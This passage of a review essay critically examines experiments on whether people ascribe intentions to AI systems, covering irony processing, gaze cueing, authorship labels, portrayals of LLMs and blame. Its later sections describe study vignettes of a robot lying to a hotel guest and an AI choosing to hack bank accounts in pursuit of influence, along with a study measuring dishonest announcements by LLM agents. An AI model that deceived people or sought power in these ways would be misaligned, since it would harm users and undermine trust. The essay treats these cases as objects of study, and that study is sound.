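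A smaller average P600 could mean that every ironic remark produced a weaker response or that fewer of them produced a full one, so it doesn't show that participants processed each remark less deeply. Fewer full responses would be unsurprising, because the AI group took many more of the replies to be mistakes.

The results on sincerity are even harder to interpret. In the AI group, people who thought of AI as more sincere had smaller irony effects in both the P200 and the P600. Rao and colleagues conclude that perceived sincerity makes irony easier to process. But they also take the smaller P600 in the AI group as a whole to mean that people put less effort into recovering an intended meaning from an AI. Both interpretations of a small P600 may be correct, but we can't tell from the voltage alone whether people found the intention easily or hardly looked for it.

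In an earlier version of the paper, Rao and colleagues reported the opposite relationship, with responses growing as perceived sincerity rose, and concluded that people who see AI as more sincere process its irony more as they would a human's. Since the researchers found a plausible explanation for each direction, the finding gives little support to either.

They report a similar pattern for trustworthiness, with smaller P300 and P600 effects in people who trusted AI more. Only 29 people supplied these ratings, yet the statistical tests have more than 130,000 degrees of freedom, as if nearly every voltage reading were separate evidence about the effect of trust. The P200 test allowed the irony effect to vary from person to person. It had only about 23 degrees of freedom and a margin of error more than five times as large, and it showed no relationship with trust. The differences between individuals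 are best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study.

### Who is moving the eyes?

Labels can also affect how people respond to a gaze, a much simpler signal than a sentence. In a gaze-cueing experiment, a face in the middle of a screen looks left or right, then a letter appears on one side, and participants press a key to identify it. They are usually a little faster when the letter appears where the face was looking, even if the gaze doesn't predict the letter's position. The gaze-cueing effect is how much faster they are, on average, than when the face looked the other way.

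*I See What You Mean* (Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues, 2012) measured how much faster people responded to a target when a pictured face looked toward it than when the face looked away. The faces were photographs of a woman and a humanoid robot. In the first experiment, participants knew only that they would see a human or a robot, and the effect was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 5 for the robot. The second experiment showed the same photographs to two new groups of 24 with different instructions. One group read that a human controlled the robot's eyes, and the effect was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 15 for the robot. The other group read that the woman was a humanlike mannequin, and the effect dropped to 4 milliseconds for both faces.

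The faces and their eye movements were identical, so the belief must have caused the change. Participants would also find it hard to produce a 10-millisecond difference on purpose to please an experimenter. But they were identifying letters, and nobody asked them what the gaze meant. They may have followed a human gaze more closely because people tend to look at things worth looking at, even when they don't intend to show those things to anyone.

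The robot with human-controlled eyes is the most interesting case for AI text. People responded to it just as they did to the woman, so its mechanical appearance did not prevent that response once they believed a person was behind the behaviour. But they could have been ascribing intention to the operator rather than the robot. Similarly, a user who learns that a human employee types a chatbot's replies may well read them as fully intended, but she will not have ascribed any more intention to the chatbot.

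Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) studied communicative intention more directly in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*. Participants saw an animated figure look at three objects and decided whether it was asking for one of them or only inspecting them. If they thought it was asking, they gave it a block. Each person completed one set of trials after reading that the figure's gaze followed human eye-movement data, and another after reading that an AI had generated the gaze.

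The final analysis covered 125 people. Eye contact had a large effect, with people giving a block in 87% of trials when the figure looked at them and 51% when it did not. The stated origin had no significant overall effect. The abstract nevertheless reports that people were more likely to see a request from the human-controlled figure when its gaze was ambiguous. The percentages barely support this. When the figure looked at the same object twice without making eye contact, people gave a block in 61.4% of trials under the human label and 59.9% under the AI label. When it made eye contact but did not look at the same object twice, they did so in 77.3% and 76.6% of trials, respectively.

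The claim in the abstract comes from a statistically significant interaction between the label and the two gaze cues. No direct comparison between labels was significant, and the interaction was not significant in either half of the experiment alone. Participants did expect the human-based figure to communicate better. The separate ratings they gave after each set of trials did not differ, but when they compared the two figures directly at the end, they slightly preferred the human-based one's communication.

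Hechler and colleagues suggest that people may now adopt the intentional stance towards AI by default, or that eye contact triggers it automatically. It seems at least as likely that the label was too weak to make a difference. Wiese and colleagues told people that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, but nobody controls a figure that reproduces recorded eye movements, and the person recorded presumably never wanted the participant's block. Participants therefore had little reason in either condition to think that a human was asking them for anything. They were also told to help the figure build a model, which made a request plausible whatever controlled the eyes.

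### When a person writes with AI's help

In the irony experiment, the AI companion was supposedly speaking for itself, but much AI-written text reaches readers under a person's name. Diamond (2024) studied this case in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, using 18 short messages such as invitations and requests for advice. Each of the 26 participants saw six messages with a note that AI had helped to write them, six with a note that it had not, and six with no note. They rated every message from 0 to 10 for tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed their intent.

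None of the differences was statistically significant. On conveying intent, messages labelled as written without AI scored 0.29 points higher than those labelled as AI-assisted (confidence interval −0.22 to 0.81). This is some evidence against a large effect of the label, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a point. The title is stronger than these results support, though Diamond acknowledges in the text that a larger sample might reveal an effect. Most participants were university students in science and technology, who may be unusually relaxed about AI.

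Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not contradict the irony result, because participants rated how well the writer had conveyed their intent, which presupposes that the writer had one. They could rate the message as clumsy, but they had no way to say that nobody meant it. They also had no obvious reason to think that nobody did, since a person had supposedly sent the message with AI's assistance.

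Diamond contrasts the result with earlier studies in which labels did matter. Liu and colleagues found that the more AI involvement the researchers stated, the less people trusted an email. Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted AI-written Airbnb host profiles less when they saw them among human-written ones, but not when every profile had the same label. However, trusting a writer differs from understanding what the writer means. A reader can distrust a host and still understand that he is offering a room with a sea view.

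*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) also measured opinions of the writer, but its participants' comments are relevant to intention. The 261 Japanese participants each read four texts, from a set that included an apology, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the supposed author. They were then told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, and rated the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts. The higher the stated percentage, the more the ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Trustworthiness and likability fell more for personal writing, such as a thank-you letter, than for factual descriptions.

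Many participants thought that modest help left the author in charge. Of the 183 comments that described the use of AI as appropriate or merely assistive, 125 were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. One reader of a technical text with 10% AI editing felt that the AI had only filled in gaps in what a human had written. But another, who was told that AI had contributed about 30% of a reflective text, wrote, "I felt the author's own intention came through a bit less." Even a stated AI share of 10% made one participant doubt the sincerity of an apology letter.

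These comments make more sense if we separate what a writer wants to say from the choice of words. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to reword her dinner invitation, reads the result and sends it. She still wants her friend to come and to recognise that she is inviting him. She has also adopted the new wording by sending it, much as people do when they sign a greetings card with a printed verse. Her communicative intention is intact, so her friend would be wrong to conclude that nobody had invited him.

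Readers of an apology often want to know that the writer has thought about what he did, as well as that he is sorry. They take his words as evidence of that thought, and the evidence is weaker if he didn't have to come up with the words himself. He may mean every sentence, but readers have less reason to be sure of it. This would explain why a little help from a machine can damage an apology but not a technical manual, even when readers still assume that a person intended to apologize.

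AI help with a message can go further than rewording. If Anna asks an AI to "write something nice to Ben" and sends the result unread, she intends to please Ben, but she can't have meant any particular compliment in it. If the message praises his cooking, which she has never tasted, Ben will naturally think she is saying that she likes his food. The label "written with AI assistance" applies to both this message and the reworded invitation, so Ben can't tell from it how much of the message Anna meant.

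## Does being told how a system was built change whether its behaviour seems intended?

Ben can learn from an authorship label that a machine helped to write the compliment about his cooking, but not why that machine gives compliments. He might learn why from a statement about how the system was built, though such statements vary in how much they reveal about any one output. "Language models are machines that predict words" applies equally to everything that any model writes. "Nobody programmed this behaviour, the model learned it" concerns one behaviour but identifies only the kind of process behind it. "Raters rewarded the model for praising any meal" is a specific claim about training history that gives a reader of "You ate so healthily" a reason to prefer one interpretation over another.

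Most of the experiments have tested general portrayals. Their results can't simply be carried over to specific claims about training.

### Machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos about large language models, each less than five minutes long. In the machine video, the narrator explained how a model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the tool video, he listed uses for the models and gave tips on wording requests. In the companion video, he claimed that "talking to LLMs is like talking to a close friend who truly cares" and ended by calling the models "social and intelligent beings".

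The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, in that order. The machine video seems closer to the design stance than to the physical one, since developers build the program to predict words and the narrator never mentions chips or electricity. If so, the experiment compared two versions of the design stance with one of the intentional stance.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups combined. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, sorted the capacities into different categories before averaging, and reported 3.37 for the companion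 video, 2.90 for the tool video, 2.80 for the machine video and 2.89 for no video.

Compared with watching no video, only the companion video changed what people ascribed to language models. People who watched the machine video, a detailed account of next-word prediction, ascribed about as much to the models as people who watched nothing. Ratings for feelings were already so low that they could hardly fall, but ratings for perception and thinking had plenty of room to drop and barely did, averaging 4.58 without a video and 4.54 after the machine video. Perhaps most participants already thought of language models as machines, and they learned little from the video that they considered relevant to what the models can do.

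Chen and colleagues checked whether the companion video affected only the capacities that the narrator had mentioned, of which they identified five, such as having a personality. The average for the other 35 was still higher after the companion video than after no video (3.05 against 2.66). From their chart of individual items, Chen and colleagues give "having intentions", the most relevant item here, as an example. However, the statistical test covers all 35 items together, so it is better evidence of a broad shift than of a particular effect on intention. The narrator had also come close to mentioning intentions by describing a friend who wants to know you better.

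In the later report, Chen and colleagues grouped items that people answered similarly. "Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, with free will and self-awareness, rather than the cognitive group, with reasoning and remembering. Participants may therefore have understood "having intentions" as a claim about an inner life. Ratings for the emotional group averaged 2.15 among participants who saw the companion video and 1.62 among the other participants.

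The instructions may also have inflated the effect. The researchers asked participants who had watched a video to base their ratings on their prior experience and on what they had just learned from it. A participant who knew little about language models and had just heard that they are social and intelligent beings was following instructions by giving higher ratings. The effect can still be real, since people do learn about AI from confident narrators. But the ratings may reflect what participants thought the video had taught them more than what they would think of a chatbot a week later.

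All three videos had a section on how models learn from large amounts of text, so the experiment did not test the effect of training history. But the narrator interpreted this learning differently. In the machine video, he or she said it allowed the model to predict sequences of words, and in the companion video, that it allowed the model to understand people and develop "the ability to show empathy and compassion". So the same fact about training can support either picture of the system. We can't tell how much these interpretations contributed, because the videos differed in other ways too.

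Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people and asked about ten of the capacities, including having intentions. The companion video raised the ratings again, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect had changed. This time participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared replies from a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video barely changed the overall figure (77% for the companion video, 75% for the machine video). The machine video made a difference only when Theta's reply contradicted itself. Its viewers then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

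People who ascribed more to language models did not rely on Theta more. This isn't surprising, since believing that a chatbot has intentions is no reason to believe what it says about scuba diving. In the first experiment, people who had watched the companion video reported less trust in the models' outputs than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). Measuring reliance is therefore a poor substitute for asking people about intention.

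### A news story that made no difference

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster (Stone, 2025), reports a similar experiment with the opposite result. The 529 participants read a news story that used either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors, then rated ChatGPT's mental capacities. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the ratings. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking but below adults, and they rated it low for experience.

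Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Judging from the published averages and margins of error, the companion video raised ratings by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations over no video. If Stone divided the participants evenly between the two stories, he would very likely have detected an effect that large, though he could have missed a much smaller one.

The abstract does not describe the stories in detail, so we can only guess at the reasons. The most obvious is that the stories portrayed AI as humanlike less strongly than the companion video did. A journalist can use an anthropomorphic metaphor without claiming that the system cares about anyone, and readers see such language all the time. Even the narrator of the machine video said that models "learn" and "pay attention". The companion video was far more extreme, and participants had to stay on the page until it finished and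 write down something they had learned.

The medium may have added to this. Chen and colleagues drew the model as a robot in the companion video but as a labelled box in the other two, so the companion video's viewers saw a character as well as hearing about one. Readers of a news story may not have seen such a picture.

The two outcome measures were more alike, since both were ratings of mental capacities. But Stone asked about ChatGPT, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about "LLMs". About 86% of the participants in their first experiment had used ChatGPT, and people's views of a product they have used may be harder to change than their views of a technical category that a video has just explained. Researchers could test this by showing the companion video and asking half the viewers about ChatGPT and the other half about LLMs.

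### "It tried" or "it was designed to"

A writer can also suggest a stance through grammar, without explaining the system. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 university students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice based on what it knew". In the other, it "was designed to provide" this advice, using the company's data. These wordings correspond closely to Dennett's intentional and design stances.

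The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The AI's average rating was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second, but there was a statistically significant interaction between the story's wording and students' experience of AI (p = 0.032). Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent, while more experienced students did not. The researchers infer that people who understand AI are less easily influenced by the wording.

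That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The students rated their own experience, and half of them put it at 10 or less out of 100, so few of them can tell us how experienced people respond. The researchers also report that the agent wording reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, although the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69). This discrepancy probably arises because the statistical model includes an interaction, so its "main effect" of wording applies only to people at zero on the experience scale.

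We would have learned little about intention even from a clear result. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" while trying to give accurate advice, so the story ruled out any intention to harm. A student could hold the AI fully responsible while still believing it meant well, or not responsible at all because the company should have tested it.

### Programmed or learned

Many people defend a machine by saying that it only did what it was programmed to do. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,153 participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved, and explained each rating.

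The researchers classified participants' explanations of their ratings for the AI system. Of the 993 they analysed, 443 mentioned programming, for example "the system was just acting based on how it was programmed". The participants who gave these explanations blamed the system about one point less than others did, and the developer half a point more, after the researchers adjusted for other things participants mentioned and for differences between the stories.

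This is a correlation, and the causal direction isn't clear. Participants explained their blame ratings after giving them, so someone who thought it silly to blame software may have cited its programming to justify the rating. The category was also broad, since it included anyone who pointed out that humans had developed the AI. That is true of every AI system and doesn't imply that programming left this one no choice.

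In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues tried to change the belief directly. They told some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer, and told the others nothing about how it had learned. They then asked how far the decision was programmed and under the developer's control. The researchers intended the statement to make the system seem more autonomous and report that it did not, although the test they print is statistically significant (p < 0.05, with a very small effect). The statement had no significant overall effect on blame, and they dropped it from their main analysis.

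They suggest that such beliefs may be hard to change. A simpler possibility is that participants saw no conflict between learning and programming, since a developer who writes a program that learns has still programmed it. Those who were told nothing may also have assumed that an AI system learns from data, in which case both groups believed much the same thing. Telling the second group that the developer had written every rule by hand would have made the comparison sharper.

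It is also hard to predict whether being told that a system "learned this by itself" will make its behaviour seem more or less intended. One reader may conclude that the system decided for itself, while another may conclude that it absorbed a pattern from old hospital records and that nobody, including the system, decided anything.

### Motives that someone else put there

Philosophers have long discussed people whose motives come from someone else. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly gives Jane an overwhelming desire to own a certain painting. Jane studies the museum's floor plan, waits for the guard's break and walks out with the painting under her coat. She clearly intended to take it, though whether she deserves blame is a hard question. Some philosophers think machines are in a similar position. On their view, a machine may choose its actions, but it isn't responsible for them because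 its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind its choices.

None of the five conditions in Malle and Knobe's account of what people count as an intentional action concerns where the agent's desire came from. If people apply these conditions consistently, learning that someone else implanted the desire should make the action seem less intentional only if it makes them doubt that the agent had the desire or met the other conditions.

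Experimental philosophers have presented ordinary people with stories about manipulated agents, but they usually ask about free will or blame. Participants might blame a manipulated thief less than an ordinary one and still think she meant to steal. Researchers would need to ask about her intention separately.

These stories are also hard to apply to language models because readers know that Jane has the desire, and only its origin is unusual. People who learn that developers trained a chatbot to praise meals don't learn whether the training gave it a desire to please or was only, in Malle's terms, a plain cause. If they then ascribe less intention to the chatbot, they may think that implanted motives don't count, or that it never had a motive.

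### What a specific claim about training could do

It is hard to find a published experiment that shows people the same language model output, varies a specific claim about the model's training, and asks whether the model meant what it wrote. The studies of portrayals and blame do not fill this gap, because a specific claim about training can change how someone interprets an output without changing what they think the system can do.

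Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is in a teasing mood when a user mentions fried chicken. She thinks a teasing chatbot would reply "You ate so healthily" half the time, and one that wasn't teasing would do so by mistake only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the chatbot is teasing, given that reply, are 0.20 × 0.50 to 0.80 × 0.05, or 2.5 to 1, so she is about 71% confident that it is teasing.

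Now she learns that raters rewarded the model for praising any meal, so it would give this reply half the time even when it wasn't teasing. The odds become 0.20 × 0.50 to 0.80 × 0.50, or 1 to 4, and her confidence falls to 20%. She hasn't changed her mind about whether the chatbot can joke or how likely it was to joke here. But the reply is no longer evidence of a joke, because it is equally likely whether or not the chatbot is joking.

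If she had learned instead that developers fine-tuned the model on banter, she might have raised the chance of a teasing mood from 20% to 50%, making the odds 10 to 1 in favour of a tease. Both claims are about training, but the first makes the reply seem much less like a joke and the second makes it seem more like one. The average effect across people told about training could therefore be near zero even if every reader had changed her mind.

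The evidence therefore supports only two narrow conclusions. A vivid portrayal of language models as companions raises people's ratings of their capacities, probably including the capacity to have intentions, and a short account of how they work does not noticeably lower those ratings. We can't conclude from the machine video or Stone's news stories that training claims have no effect on perceived intention, or from the explanations that Lima and colleagues collected that mentioning training makes behaviour seem unintended.

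The two phrases people use most often are also vaguer than the claims in the example. "It was trained to do this" implies that somebody wanted the behaviour, so a reader may attribute the intention to the chatbot's developers instead of the chatbot. "It picked this up from its data" implies that nobody asked for the behaviour. Some readers will therefore see it as a mindless habit, but others may find it more natural to treat it as the chatbot's own.

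### An experiment that would settle it

A suitable experiment would show all readers the same ambiguous replies, such as the one about the chicken, and vary only a sentence about the chatbot's training. It would need to distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that readers treat the sentence as evidence about what this chatbot tends to do, as in the calculation above. The second is that a reminder that a system was trained makes its behaviour seem less intended, whatever the training involved. The table compares readers who are told about the training with readers who are told nothing, and shows how each hypothesis predicts the share who think the chatbot was teasing will differ.

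| What readers learn | If they use it as evidence | If any mention of training reduces intention |
|---|---|---|
| Raters rewarded friendly teasing | Higher | Lower |
| The model picked up sarcasm from web text | Higher | Lower |
| Raters rewarded praise for any meal | Lower | Lower |
| Developers trained the model for three months | No change | Lower |

The sentence about three months mentions training but doesn't help explain the reply. If it lowered the share as much as the sentence about praise did, readers would be reacting to the mere idea of training.

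Participants should first explain in their own words why the chatbot gave the reply, before researchers suggest any answers. They could then choose between a tease, a misunderstanding, politeness and a habit with no particular aim. Researchers should ask separately whether the chatbot expected the user to get the joke, whether its developers wanted such replies, whether it can have intentions at all, and whether anyone deserves blame. The answers could show whether a claim about training leads participants to stop seeing an intention or only to attribute it to somebody else. The stories should also keep the source of the goal constant, because *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people distinguish a user's contribution from an AI's.

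Another group of participants should read the same replies attributed to a human employee, with matching sentences about the employee's background. If a manager trains a waiter to tease customers, the waiter presumably still means his jokes. If participants accept this about the waiter but not about the chatbot, the difference would come from what they think training does to a machine.

The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them, though fewer would be enough if each person judged many replies under different sentences. Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by actually fine-tuning several models in the ways described and choosing replies that all of them produced word for word.

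## When an AI system deceives or does harm, do people see intent in it?

People usually think deliberate harm is worse than an accident, so it matters whether they see intent when a machine misleads a customer or empties a bank account. In experiments that used stories about such cases, participants readily called a robot a liar and blamed an AI system for a crime. It is less clear how often they thought the machine had meant to do wrong, because most of the questions didn't ask about intent.

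### A robot at the reception desk

According to the linguists Coleman and Kay, a typical lie is a false statement by a speaker who believes it is false and intends to deceive. Not every case has all three features. Suppose Tom tells his boss that his train was late, believing that it ran on time, but the train really was late. He has said something true while trying to deceive. In Coleman and Kay's study, 70% of participants said that a speaker in this position was lying.

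Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people judge machines in the same way. His 333 US participants read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced, AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. In one version Mary is in her office, and in the other she has gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true.

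The table shows how many participants answered "yes" to each question. Kneer gives exact percentages only for lying, but the others can be calculated from his regression coefficients.

| Question | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
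| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

In Kneer's study, people judged a robot that made a false statement almost exactly as they judged a human who did. They blamed the two about equally, whether the statement was true or false. Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to machines just as they do to humans.

The robot and the human differed significantly only in whether participants thought they intended to deceive. When the statement happened to be true, nearly everyone thought the human had intended to deceive the guest, but about a fifth of participants did not think so of the robot. Most of this gap comes from the human, whose figure rose from 83% when his statement was false to 97% when it was true. There is no obvious reason why being right by accident should make a person seem more deceitful, so the difference needs replicating before anyone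 draws strong conclusions from it. If it does replicate, perhaps some people need to see a deception succeed before they believe that a machine was attempting one.

The story also stated that Ken "thinks" Mary is in her office, and readers who accept this can hardly avoid concluding that he meant to mislead the guest. The experiment therefore shows that people will infer an intention to deceive when told that a robot believes one thing and says the opposite, but it doesn't show that they would have ascribed the belief without being told about it. People also don't ascribe intentions to robots in every kind of story. Kneer mentions another study in which people were willing to call a robot's painting art but not to say that the robot wanted to make a painting or made one intentionally.

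Participants had no way to say that the hotel, rather than the robot, wanted to turn the guest away. This matters because people can call a machine deceptive without thinking it intends anything. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* describes a dispute about robots that display emotions they don't have. Some researchers think such displays leave people open to manipulation, while others think they are not deceptive if the robot's design gives people accurate expectations. Both sides can agree that the robot doesn't intend to fool anyone.

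In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people read about a robot that lied, concealed an ability or seemed to have one that it lacked. They judged the concealed ability the most deceptive. The researchers also asked how far participants believed that other agents were involved in the deception. The hotel experiment did not include this question, which matters because the casing's designer is the obvious person to suspect when a robot's casing hides its camera.

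### Can a system without beliefs lie?

Some philosophers would say that everyone who called the robot a liar was mistaken. To lie, a speaker must say something she believes to be false, so a system without beliefs cannot lie. The same objection applies to the intention to deceive, since acting intentionally requires a belief and a desire.

Kneer replies that a machine can carry information and can also represent it as true or false. It can have goals too, even if we hesitate to call them desires. Suppose the hotel robot's database lists Mary as being in her office, and the robot tells the guest she is out because its goal is to keep visitors away from her. The robot then has something that functions as a belief and something that functions as a desire. Whether this is enough for lying depends on what counts as a belief or a desire, and philosophers disagree about that.

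Kneer adds that the dispute matters little in practice, because our everyday ideas about minds determine how we treat robots. This is right if we want to predict whether guests will feel cheated, but it is less helpful for the hotel's technicians. If an out-of-date database causes the robot to say that Mary is out, a technician who takes the statement for a lie will look for a goal behind it and may never check the database.

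Some philosophers think instead that language models neither lie nor tell the truth but produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for talk whose speaker does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. These philosophers think the word fits language models well because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not it is true. If a chatbot invents a court case, for example, whether the case exists may have played no part in how it produced the citation.

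The view that language models are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, indifferent to the truth, is plausible for invented citations but doubtful as a claim about everything a model writes. Developers train models to give correct answers, and on many questions a model's answer depends reliably on facts it has learned or looked up. It would be odd to call the model indifferent to the truth on those questions. Frankfurt's bullshitter also wants something, such as to impress his audience, so a system with no beliefs or desires would not be a bullshitter in the full sense.

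The hotel experiment can't settle this dispute, because what people say about Ken doesn't determine whether any real system has beliefs. It also can't show whether people would prefer "bullshit" to "lie" as a description, since Ken knows where Mary is supposed to be and says the opposite. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the robot has no information about Mary and says she is out because guests usually accept this answer. Participants could then choose whether to call the answer a lie, an honest mistake or talk without regard for the truth.

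When Ken's statement was false, somewhat more people said he had lied than said he had intended to deceive. One of Kneer's reviewers suggested that the difference came from people who saw an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker says something he believes to be false without caring whether anyone believes it. For example, Ken might only want the guest to go away. An indifferent lie differs from bullshit in Frankfurt's sense because Ken has a view about whether his statement is true.

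Researchers who study models can avoid the question of belief by defining lying in terms of behaviour. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language model agents playing a sustainability game announced what they intended to do on their next turn. The researchers counted an announcement as dishonest if the agent then did something else. By this measure, 44% of announcements were dishonest when the agents did not have permission to lie, and 65% when they had permission.

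This definition is easy to apply, but it also covers cases that aren't lies. A player may announce an attack and then change her mind, or an agent may be inconsistent because it chooses its move without using its earlier announcement. To call the announcement a lie, we would need evidence that the agent already expected to act differently at the time. Evaluators have to look for that evidence in the model and its behaviour, not in readers' opinions.

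### Knowing about a harm and wanting it

A machine can also do harm through its actions. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 US participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot equipped with AI, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with a dry season, in which many people became seriously ill, or with a rainy one, which diluted the fertilizer so that nobody suffered.

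Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that he knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to. Overall, they ascribed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the employee and the company. The desire ratings are more informative than the knowledge ratings, because participants had read whether Jarvis knew about the pollution but not whether he wanted it. They agreed more that he wanted to pollute the water if he knew about the pollution, but even then the average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. They seem to have understood that a farmer, human or robotic, can accept pollution for the sake of a better harvest without wanting it.

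Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater", but they leave this question out of their summary of the results. The answers might have differed from those about desire. Knobe found in other research that people often call a harmful side effect intentional if the agent knew about it and didn't care, so we can't infer from the results for desire whether people thought the robot had polluted the water intentionally.

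The weather, which determined whether anyone became ill, had a stranger effect. When people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody became ill. Stuart and Kneer report a similar pattern for knowledge, which participants attributed to the robot less when harm followed than when it did not. But the story had stated that Jarvis knew, and the weather afterwards can't have changed what he knew when he chose the fertilizer.

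One of their explanations is that when people get hurt, we look for a human who can answer for it. They offer this to explain the blame ratings, but it could apply to knowledge too, since it is easier to excuse a robot that did not know what it was doing. If this is right, people sometimes adjust what they ascribe to a machine to suit a decision about whom to hold responsible, which would matter to anyone reviewing a serious AI incident.

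However, the evidence on knowledge is weak, and the pattern for blame is better supported. The difference between the robot's knowledge ratings with and without harm narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the overall analysis found no significant interaction between agent type and outcome. The robot did score significantly below the employee when Jarvis knew and harm followed (p = 0.027), but this was one of many comparisons.

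Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant these ascriptions literally. They showed participants the story again and asked how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Participants did not prefer any of the more cautious statements for the robot, although they might be expected to if people only speak loosely when they say that a robot knows something.

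This is some evidence that people still agree that a robot "knew" something when they are also shown an alternative. But participants rated each statement separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Someone who thinks that a robot can only have information might still agree that it "knew" in a loose sense. Participants may also have missed the point of the quotation marks. Researchers could learn more by asking participants to pick the most accurate statement.

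### Who decided to rob the bank?

Participants who read the stories about Ken and Jarvis didn't learn where the machine's goal had come from. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five experiments that varied the goal's origin. British and American participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

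In the first experiment, Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided on its own to do this by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI higher than Henry on causation (80 versus 42), blame (78 versus 45) and ability to foresee the losses (68 versus 38).

The second experiment compared three levels of AI autonomy. At the low level, Henry told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts, so he set both the goal and the means. At the medium level, as in the first experiment, Henry set the goal and the AI chose the means. At the high level, Henry only mentioned his political ambitions. The AI had come to value influence, concluded that money would help it gain more, and decided for itself to hack the bank.

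| Who set the goal and the means | Causality (AI / Henry) | Blame (AI / Henry) | Foreseeability (AI / Henry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry set both | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| Henry set the goal, the AI chose the means | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| The AI set both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

When Henry specified the crime, he received higher ratings than the AI, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, it was rated higher than Henry. The reported group sizes of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162, three more than the reported 159 people recruited, but an error of this size could not explain such large differences.

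The wording of the stories may explain part of these results, because it gives readers more information than who set the goal. The low-autonomy story calls Henry "a malicious user", while the medium-autonomy one calls him just "a user" and says that the AI "took the initiative".

Whether the AI also set the goal made no significant difference. Its ratings in the medium and high versions were within two points of each other on all three questions, though with groups this size the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five points. Although the AI was trying to help a user in one version and seeking power in the other, it decided to steal the money in both. Wanting money is also harmless in itself, so participants may have focused on who decided to rob the bank and paid little attention to who first wanted the money. If so, the experiment shows the effect of the stated source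 of a plan more than of a goal. A better test would use a harmful goal, such as ruining the bank, and vary only whether the user or the AI had set it.

In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Being ordered to commit the crime reduced Henry's blame much less than it had reduced the AI's in the second experiment. Henry's blame rating was 94 when he chose the crime himself and 87 when the AI told him to commit it. The AI's rating had fallen from 74 when it chose the crime to 47 when Henry ordered it.

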